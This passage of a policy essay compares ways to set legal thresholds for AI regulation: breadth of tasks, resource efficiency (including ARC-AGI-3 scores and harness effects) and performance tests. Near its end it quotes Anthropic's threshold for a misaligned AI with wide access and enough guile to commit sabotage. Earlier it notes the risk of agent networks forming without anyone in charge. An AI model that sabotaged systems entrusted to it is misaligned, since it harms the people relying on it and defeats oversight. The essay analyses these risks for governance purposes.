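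Comparing the same ability across models avoids that last problem and is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, while the next-best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. Yet Flash scored slightly higher than Pro, 5.06 against 4.90, on the single dimension that combines integrating information and cognitive control. Knowledge and language varied relatively little across the six models. Two models from the same developer and generation can therefore be nearly equal in one ability and far apart in another, which a single index would show as a moderate difference in overall capability. The sizes of the two models have not been published, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the planning gap comes from scale.

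## Thresholds based on breadth

A profile of separate abilities can show that two models match in most things and differ in planning, but a legal duty has to begin at some point on a scale. One candidate scale is breadth, the number of distinct kinds of task that a system does competently. The case for it has four steps:

1. Some serious harms require many skills at once.
2. Nobody can check a broad system by testing one use at a time.
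3. Testers can measure breadth.
4. Extra duties should therefore begin at a certain level of breadth.

### Harms that need several skills

Deliberate misuse usually takes several steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) represents them as an attack tree, a diagram of which steps depend on which others. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding up the results. When every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a low probability at one step can make the whole plan unlikely to succeed.

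Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan needs five independent skills. An even system that succeeds at each with probability 0.8 completes the plan with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. An uneven system with success rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average, but completes the plan with probability 0.09.

| Situation | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| The plan needs all five skills | 0.33 | 0.09 |
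| The same, with two attempts at each step | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| A person supplies the fifth skill | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| The harm needs only the first skill | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For a given average, the plan is most likely to work when all the success rates are equal, which is the best argument for watching breadth. But the uneven system is more dangerous when causing a harm takes only one skill that it has mastered, or when its user already has the skill it lacks. Equal success rates also help little when they are low. A system that succeeds 60% of the time at everything has a 0.08 probability of completing the plan, slightly lower than that of the uneven system.

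Long plans require high reliability for the same reason. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that a person doing a 20-step task must get each step right 97% of the time to complete the task about half the time.

In biology, current AI help looks more like the uneven system. Nikki Teran, of the nonprofit NTI, writes that early studies find no significant benefit to novices doing hands-on laboratory work, but substantial benefit in computational biology. Breadth matters most for users who lack many skills. A novice who relies on AI for everything would therefore probably fail at the laboratory bench, while a trained biologist might need help only with the computation. Candace S.Y. (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk depends on what the AI can do, the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratories and materials,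 and the safeguards in place.

### Checking one use at a time

Aguirre distinguishes between unpredictability in a program's scope, its behaviour and its results. A chess program's moves may surprise everyone, but it won't do anything except play chess, so only its results are unpredictable. All three can be unpredictable in a general-purpose model. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text accurately, and it acquired many abilities that they had not predicted or intended.

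This affects how systems can be tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues place their "menu" and general systems on a longer list of system types, which starts with a system that does one task once and ends with an "incremental" system, whose tasks depend on one another. A tester can check each task on a menu system's list. A general system has no such list, and with an incremental system the tester also has to consider combinations of tasks. Fifty kinds of task allow 1,225 pairs and more than two million sets of five. Testers cannot try every set to find the few that would be dangerous.

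A developer could deploy a model with broad knowledge for only a fixed set of tasks. K. Eric Drexler gives the example of translation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job is still only to turn one text into another.

However, the restriction protects only that deployment, and the same model may be available elsewhere on other terms. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations have focused on standard release to outside users, with less consistent attention to other settings that may change the risk, such as trusted access programmes for selected users. The difficulty of checking a broad system is therefore a good reason to place duties on the model's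 developer, but a weaker reason to place them on a business that uses the model for a single bounded task.

### Generality, capability and control

If a system is also general in the formal sense, a tester can check it by difficulty instead of by use. Burden and Hernández-Orallo discuss this in their position paper, which treats generality, capability and control as three separate factors in risk. By control they mean how reliable and deliberate an agent's actions are. An assistant that sometimes fails at easy tasks because it acts partly at random has low control, which may make it hazardous.

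They define all three factors for a simple grid world. An agent starts in one cell and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward for reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. Some cells are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there for the rest of the episode. Each layout of goal, pits and starting cell is a separate environment $\mu$, and its difficulty depends on how often an agent that moves at random would succeed:

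$$\text{difficulty}(\mu) = 1 - P(\text{random agent reaches the goal in } \mu)$$

If the random agent succeeds 30% of the time, the difficulty is 0.7. Capability is again the area under the agent characteristic curve, but generality here is how steeply the curve falls. An agent that reaches the goal only when it is nearby is general but not very capable. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised. For an agent $\pi$, control in one environment is

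$$c(\pi, \mu) = H_{\max} - H(\mu, \pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states that the agent is expected to visit, which is high if it wanders all over the grid, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. Overall control is the average of $c$ over the environments in which the agent is likely to succeed. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all environments.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control means less risk here, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful path has fewer chances to fall into a pit. This isn't true of every agent. An agent that always walks the same direct route to the goal and ignores pits has high control, because it visits few cells when it succeeds, yet it falls into every pit on its route. Those failures don't lower its control, which is measured only in the environments where it succeeds. A careful agent that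 walks around pits sometimes has to visit more cells, so it can have less control and less risk.

They expect generality to have both good and bad effects on safety. A more general system is good at more tasks, so safety guarantees take longer to construct. But at a fixed capability, it succeeds less often at the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous, and its behaviour at each difficulty is more "expectable". This predictability helps people who rely on the system but does less to prevent misuse, because people can know that a system will succeed at every easy task without knowing which of those successes could contribute to harm.

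The paper defines measures but runs no large experiment, so these expectations about risk are arguments rather than findings. The expectations also don't apply directly to breadth. Burden and Hernández-Orallo first describe generality as the number and types of domains a system can handle, but they switch to the slope of the curve because types of domain are hard to define.

### Counting kinds of task

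Anyone who writes a breadth threshold into law has to solve the problem that they avoided. A system that translates between any two of 100 languages might do one kind of task, or 9,900 if each direction between each pair counts separately. The count also depends on the pass mark. In the five-skill illustration, the even system is competent at five skills and the uneven one at four if competence means success at least 75% of the time. Raise the pass mark to 85% and the even system is competent at none, while the uneven one still has four. (The Joint Research Centre's threshold tests had a milder version of this problem, since requiring one domain more or fewer could change a model's status.)

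Averaging performance over many tasks avoids the pass mark but needs weights. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a simple theorem about this. In simplified notation, if $p_j$ is a system's performance on task $j$, and the weights $w_j$ can be anything from 0 up as long as they add up to 1, then

$$\min_{w} \sum_j w_j \, p_j = \min_j \, p_j$$

A system's average is lowest when all the weight is on its worst task, and it then equals the system's performance on that task. Depending on the weights, the uneven system's average can be anything from 0.1 to 1. A fixed pass mark can therefore identify a system as general under every weighting only if the system passes on every task.

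The theorem doesn't rule out a breadth threshold, because a regulator needs only one published weighting. It does mean that somebody has to choose the weights and defend them. The natural choice for a safety rule is to give most weight to skills that contribute to serious harm, but the more a regulator does this, the closer the measure comes to testing dangerous capabilities rather than breadth.

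Drexler's idea of a task space offers a way to measure breadth without counting tasks. Similar tasks lie close together in the space, and each AI service covers a region of it. The 9,900 kinds of translation would probably cluster in one region, so a translation system would have little breadth even though it did thousands of nominally different tasks. Machine-learning systems already represent words, images and products as points in spaces with tens to thousands of dimensions. However, Drexler proposes the task space mainly as a way to match tasks with services, and distance in such spaces can be defined in several ways, so the size of a region would depend on which definition the regulator used.

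### Specialised biological models

Even a perfect measure of breadth would miss some dangerous systems, and models built for biology are the clearest example. In *Global Risk Index*, slides for a January 2026 seminar, Zakaria (2026) describes biological design tools as a different "threat surface" from language models. These tools save medical researchers years of laboratory work, but they could also help someone design pathogens or get around existing medical defences.

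The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for the index and rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. A tool can earn this rating without general abilities such as writing essays or booking flights. The technology has also moved beyond predicting the properties of natural organisms. McPhillips (2026), in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, reports that scientists used an AI program to create viral genomes that differ from those of any known natural virus.

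A narrow tool supplies only part of what a harmful plan requires. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes an especially damaging scenario in which a sophisticated actor uses AI-enabled tools to design a biological agent, and then has to produce and release it. This actor resembles the person in the illustration who supplies the fifth skill and raises the uneven system's chance of success to 0.90. The "Red" ratings therefore show that breadth is a poor guide to the danger from people who already have most of the skills, though they don't show that anyone with a laptop could cause a catastrophe.

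Defenders of a breadth threshold can reply that it needn't be the only one. A government could add a list of sensitive subjects in which even a narrow system would have extra duties. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), likewise treats the governance of biological AI tools separately from the biological risks of general-purpose models. This arrangement is sensible, but defenders who accept it concede that some duties should depend on what a system can do in one subject, whatever its breadth.

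### Many narrow services

Drexler raises a different difficulty, which is that a collection of narrow systems can be broad even if none of its members is. He calls a sufficiently complete collection "comprehensive AI services". It would include services that build new services, and he argues that it would amount to general artificial intelligence without being a single agent.

His main evidence is the division of labour. No one person can do everything a large company does. People can learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately because each depends little on the others. A manager coordinating the specialists needs only some of what each of them knows. AI systems can also divide labour, without anyone assigning the roles. In one translation system, a coordinating component chose a few small networks from a pool of thousands for each fragment of a sentence.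 The small networks all started with the same design but specialised in different features of language during training.

A collection of services would match each task to the nearest service in task space. If no service was close enough, a slower service would train a new one, and if that failed, a broader research system would look for a new design. The matching is practical at scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds.

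Suppose instead that five services each have one of the five skills and succeed at it 95% of the time. Together they complete the plan with probability 0.77, compared with 0.33 for the even system. Even if the coordinator picks the right service only 90% of the time at each step, the probability is 0.46. A breadth threshold applied to each model separately would exempt all five.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. One agent might coordinate a financial report while others find the news, extract figures from company filings and analyse the trends. This arrangement saves money because the best available model is too expensive for most tasks. A better coordinating program could also make an existing network suddenly more capable,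 even if no individual agent had changed since it was tested. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and presents the coordination of specialised agents as a foreseeable path to artificial general intelligence.

AI agents that coordinate narrow biological tools would weaken the distinction between those tools and broad systems. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects biologists to send their questions to AI agents. The agents would call on a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. A user who didn't know how to operate the tools could then benefit from them.

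A threshold could instead measure the breadth of the whole system in use, including every tool it can call, but nearly every assistant with internet access would then cross it, because the internet offers a vast number of services to call. Counting only the tools that an operator deliberately connects would be more workable, although it would miss networks that form without an operator. For those, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that a network routinely completes but none of its members can complete alone. They add that a network may gain this ability gradually, in which case regulators would need to watch the trend as well as a threshold. It might also be hard to say who should bear the duties, since responsibility is difficult to trace through a large network of agents.

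A developer who split a broad model into narrow services to stay below a threshold might make it safer. Drexler thinks that separate services with bounded tasks are easier to direct than one agent with broad goals. But he also thinks the services could help malicious people, or help someone build a dangerous agent, and that interactions between them could produce unintended agent-like behaviour.

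### Breadth only in combination

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a rule based on more than breadth. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting without much human oversight. Generality, in his sense, is close to breadth, but a general system must also do tasks its developers didn't specifically train it for and be able to learn new ones. He considers a system's intelligence high if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

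His proposed tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One is strong | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Two are strong | Registration | Safety case and independent audits, with official approval |
| RT-3 | All three are strong | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, an off-switch that nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
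| RT-4 | The system also exceeds $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. The prohibition in RT-4 would last until an international agreement lifted it. Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of systems with all three properties, who would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but weak.

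The combination handles weak all-rounders better than a plain breadth threshold. Its main weakness is that it counts properties without considering what a system is for. Aguirre classes DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence only, so it would be in RT-1 along with chess programs. He acknowledges in a note that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

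He also rates MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which would put it in RT-2. As with AlphaGo, the learning method is general but the trained program isn't. A rule that doesn't specify which of the two it covers could require independent audits of a program that plays only chess.

The exemption for passive systems may not cover much either. Aguirre would deny it to any system that could act for itself after modest changes, and he accepts that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. If so, a strong general model would usually end up in RT-3 whether or not its developer sold it as an agent. Aguirre thinks it would be safer to get both generality and capability by combining limited components under close human control, and he cites Drexler in support. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind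 of structure when it forms without anyone in charge.

### The five test cases

The next table shows how the five systems rate under a plain breadth threshold and under Aguirre's tiers. The ratings are approximate because neither has an agreed test.

| System | Plain breadth threshold | Aguirre's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Below | RT-1, for intelligence |
| Large model of biological sequences | Below if biology is one kind of task; possibly above if each genomic task counts separately | RT-1, for intelligence, or higher because of its subject |
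| Cheap assistant for easy tasks | Above | RT-1, for generality, or RT-2 if it acts without much supervision |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Probably above | RT-1 to RT-3, depending on its skill and autonomy |
| Frontier language model | Above | RT-3, or RT-4 above the compute limits |

A plain breadth threshold correctly exempts the chess engine and flags the frontier model. Its worst error is that it flags the cheap assistant but may exempt the biological model, which is the reverse of what safety requires. Flagging the assistant would be tolerable if the threshold were only a trigger, but not if it halted work. Requiring competence at harder tasks would exempt the assistant, but covering the biological model would still take a rule specific to biology.

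Distilled models are the strongest case for measuring breadth, because a test of breadth would detect the many kinds of task they can do, even if their own training used little compute. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so a regulator can use a breadth threshold to delay a release, though not to decide in advance which training runs to examine.

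## Thresholds based on resource efficiency

A test of breadth would catch a small distilled model, but it wouldn't measure how cheaply other people could make a similar model or how many copies they could run. Both depend on resource efficiency, which is a natural candidate for a threshold because some definitions of intelligence already include it. But a very efficient system can be harmless, and comparing two systems' efficiency requires first choosing a task and a level of performance.

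### Definitions that include cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined intelligence in 2008 as efficient cross-domain optimisation. An agent optimises by steering events towards outcomes it prefers, and Yudkowsky measures its optimisation power by how rare such outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one an agent brings about, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Efficiency is this power divided by the resources used. The cross-domain condition excludes specialists such as beavers, which build dams, and bees, which build hives, whereas a person can learn to build either by watching them.

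Goertzel calls his own performance-per-resource measure efficient pragmatic general intelligence. In simplified notation, it is

$$\sum_c w_c \, \frac{V_c}{Q_c}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of a context, $V_c$ is the agent's expected performance in it, and $Q_c$ is the computation the agent uses there. Dividing has an odd effect. In the earlier sampling example, one sample gives an accuracy of 0.70 per sample and five give only 0.17 per sample, so the ratio always favours taking one. Resource-rational analysis subtracts the cost of thinking instead, and favours five samples when they are cheap.

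The AI researcher François Chollet counts information, not computation. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to adapt. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

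- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks that count.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which a system has solved the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning the practice and feedback through which the system reaches that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
- $P_T$, the system's priors, is the share of the solution that it has before it starts practising.
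- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant new information that practice provides.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system can't get from its priors or from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

Chollet measures the last three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems both reach the required skill on a task with $\omega_T\theta_T = 1$, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2. The one that needs 0.4 of experience scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1, and the one that needs 1.0 scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. A system with the whole solution built in has a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

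The formula rates the learner, not what it produces. In Chollet's example, a training algorithm for games can be intelligent in his sense, but the finished network that plays one game is only a "skill program". Regulators mostly have to decide about finished models, although language models can also learn a little during use. The formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the definition, questions whether intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

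### Four kinds of efficiency

Chollet notes that other settings may call for efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk. For AI thresholds, four kinds matter most:

| Efficiency in | What it counts | Who gains from an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, examples or practice needed to reach a given performance | Developers without large collections of data |
| Training compute | FLOP needed to train a model to a given performance | Developers with few chips |
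| Running cost | Money, energy or inference compute per task | Anyone who wants to run many copies |
| Actions | Steps taken in an environment to reach a goal | Users for whom each step is slow, expensive or risky |

One kind of efficiency can come at the expense of another. A developer who trains a small model for unusually long uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each later answer. A model that considers thousands of options before each move may need few moves but still use a lot of compute.

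### Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper about it, describes puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. The benchmark counts actions as the only resource, so a model loses no points for reasoning longer between moves.

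The score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI takes and $h$ is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores 0. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the limit as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.) Later levels count more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1.

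Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the third, and doesn't complete the last two. It scores $(1 + 2 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or 25%. It would have scored 40% with perfect efficiency on the third level, so most of the missing points come from the levels it didn't finish. The score combines capability with action efficiency.

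Results rose extremely fast in 2026, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. The private games in this table are those ARC Prize uses to test commercial models:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, with no added tools | Private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Private | 7.8% |
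| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps its reasoning and summarises old moves | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Private | 99.9% |

The July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come mainly from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, which tripled the score and cut the model's output to a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official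 scores use standardised settings so that comparisons are fair. The result for Claude Opus 5, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was the highest under the official rules at the time.

ARC Prize now reports two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but the list doesn't include the setup for either score.

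ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that a system can use few actions and still be expensive to run. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 private games. People cost about $13 per attempted game, and the electricity to run a human brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra therefore needed about half as many actions as a typical successful player but cost about 25 times as much. More reasoning per move didn't always increase the cost. On the Standard harness, a run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while a run with reasoning turned off cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%.

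Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after models could finish the games. The rise during 2026 probably came more from models understanding games they had previously failed to understand than from gradually using fewer moves.

### Why cheaper capability could be riskier

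Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens when the same money buys a better model. Their compute efficiency combines two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it.
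- The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the largest developers get further with the same budget.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for data.

Suppose performance depends only on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A small laboratory can use $10^{23}$ FLOP and a large company can use $10^{25}$. If methods become 100 times as efficient, the laboratory can match the company's old model, and the company can build one that would previously have taken $10^{27}$ FLOP. The gap between them is still a factor of 100. But if performance stops improving beyond the level that previously took $10^{26}$ FLOP, the gap shrinks to a factor of 10.

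Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling, and the ARC results include a clear example. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, on the same day in September 2026. Both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest test in the series. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Flash scored 35.0%. Flash had caught up only on the test where scores could barely rise further. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was still above July's highest, 30.2%, although a different setup may explain part of the difference. These results are only weak evidence about diffusion to small developers, because Google is one of the largest.

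The access effect makes misuse harder to prevent because a government must deal with more developers. The performance effect means that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the largest developers, which gives governments and defenders some time. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. They first assume that people can use only models they train themselves, then drop this assumption because a developer may release a model's parameters or a thief may steal them.

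Once someone has a model's parameters, the compute needed to run it matters more than the compute used to train it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. If one copy needs ten chips, a cluster of 100,000 can run 10,000 copies at once, and halving the computation per answer doubles the work they can do. A threshold based on training compute would not account for the number of copies or the gain in efficiency.

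### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a yearly factor of $r$, the time for a requirement to fall from $F_0$ to $F_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(F_0/F_1)}{\ln r}$$

For a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, this gives:

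| Requirement falls to | At 3 times less a year | At 60 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

The last row is roughly the amount of computation one A100 chip can do in a year of continuous use. Neither rate is certain to hold for that long or to apply to training runs that small. The uncertainty matters a great deal to a regulator, because after only two years the low rate cuts the requirement by a factor of 9 and the high rate cuts it by a factor of 3,600.

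Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of task and period. Pilz and colleagues describe two studies of image recognition. One found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous early network, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The other extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Dollar costs fall faster because chips also improve. The price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of at least 3.8 a year.

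For language models, the definition of "the same capability" may matter more. A study can hold constant either how well a model predicts text or how well it scores on practical problems. Pilz and colleagues point out that prediction improves smoothly while a particular skill may appear abruptly, so the two methods can give very different estimates of the savings. A study that compares benchmark scores may also count gains from post-training, distillation or longer reasoning as gains in training efficiency. Outsiders also have to work with incomplete data. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

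### Problems with an efficiency limit

A pocket calculator multiplies numbers using a tiny fraction of the energy a language model needs, so any threshold based only on efficiency in operation would include it, even though it is harmless. Chollet's formula correctly gives the calculator a score of 0, because its designers built the solution in. But a finished program for designing toxins would also score 0 if it had nothing left to learn, and it would be just as useful to someone planning harm however it had acquired the skill.

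Efficiency also has no meaning without a fixed task. Chollet says a fair comparison needs the same scope of tasks, similar priors and a level of skill that both systems can reach. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of problems at $1 per problem and another solves 90% at $10 per problem. The first gives 0.6 correct answers per dollar and the second 0.09. If the dangerous problems are among those that only the second can solve, the less dangerous model gets the higher efficiency score. A regulator could avoid this by asking which models can do a specified dangerous task for less than a specified price, but that would be a capability threshold with a price limit.

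A limit on efficiency could also discourage useful improvements. More efficient models use less electricity and are cheaper, so people and laboratories with little money can use them, and developers compete to offer them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises better results with fewer output tokens. A developer near the limit could comply by adding pointless calculations, which would make the model less efficient without reducing its capability. If the model's parameters leaked, someone else could remove those calculations.

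Governments would struggle to limit efficiency research by rationing chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and uses the experiments in the original papers to estimate the compute behind each. Nine needed a negligible number of operations because they did the same mathematics faster. Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have allowed about half of the 36. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate what researchers actually used. But researchers under a cap would probably economise, and might concentrate on methods that need less compute, contrary to the cap's purpose.

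In his 2026 paper, Barnett proposes restricting the research directly, as part of an international agreement to halt frontier training. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work. He expects that compliance would be hard to verify, especially in secret state programmes, and that people's knowledge of a method would be almost impossible to undo. The proposal is at least coherent as a route to a complete halt, but it is far too drastic for a rule meant only to trigger tests.

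The five test cases show the same problems. This table assumes that a regulator compares each system with others at the tasks it does best:

| System | Limit on training-compute efficiency | Limit on running-cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Above | Probably above |
| Large model of biological sequences | Unclear without an agreed rival | Below on long sequences |
| Cheap assistant for easy tasks | Probably above | Above |
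| Small model distilled from a large one | Above, if the large model's training is left out | Above |
| Frontier language model | Above, compared with older models | Below |

A running-cost limit would cover the chess engine and the assistant but miss the frontier model and the biological model. A training-compute limit would do a little better but still cover the chess engine. Only the distilled model supports the proposal, because people can run many copies of it cheaply.

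### Efficiency as a guide to revising other thresholds

Defenders of the idea can reply that efficiency should set how fast other thresholds change, not be a threshold itself. A compute threshold meant to catch models with a fixed capability has to fall as reaching that capability takes less compute. This use of efficiency doesn't penalise anyone for saving resources, and a regulator can exclude chess engines and calculators by choosing a relevant capability to track.

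Writing a rate of decline into law would be unwise because the estimates vary so widely. Starting from $10^{25}$ FLOP, the trigger would fall to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ after a year at the low estimate and $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ at the high one. A regulator would do better to find out each year the least training compute anyone has used to reach the chosen capability. That figure would probably be too high, because developers' unpublished methods may be ahead of whatever the regulator can find.

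The tests would also have to stay secret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3, while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, correctly used the benchmark's code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation takes this as a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A small model that had been trained on similar puzzles could pass a test using few resources without having the wider capability, and a regulator who relied on its result would lower the trigger too far.

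Efficiency can also help regulators assess individual models. If a model performs much better than expected from its reported training compute, the developer may have distilled it from a larger model, found a new method or left some of the training out of the report. A regulator would want to know about any of these, and asking takes little effort. The comparison works only for models whose developers report their training compute, so the reporting threshold has to be well below the threshold for other duties.

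## Thresholds based on raw performance

A regulator could also set the threshold on performance, regardless of how the developer achieved it. There are three main ways to measure performance. Developers test for specific dangerous abilities under their own safety frameworks. A study for the European Commission combines several benchmarks into one overall score. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring the danger but usually produce results late, while pretraining loss is available early but reveals little about any particular danger.

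### Tests for specific hazards

Large developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out what the company will do if a model has one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives an example of how to test for such a capability. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

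Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A system significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A system can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing one |
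| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a system that has wide access to sensitive assets and enough independence and guile that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe |
| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress |

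Some of these thresholds depend on more than capability. A system could cross the misalignment threshold without improving if a company gave it more access and relied on it more. The threshold for new weapons depends on what a well-funded team could do with the model's help, so a narrow design tool could cross it by supplying the one skill the team lacked.

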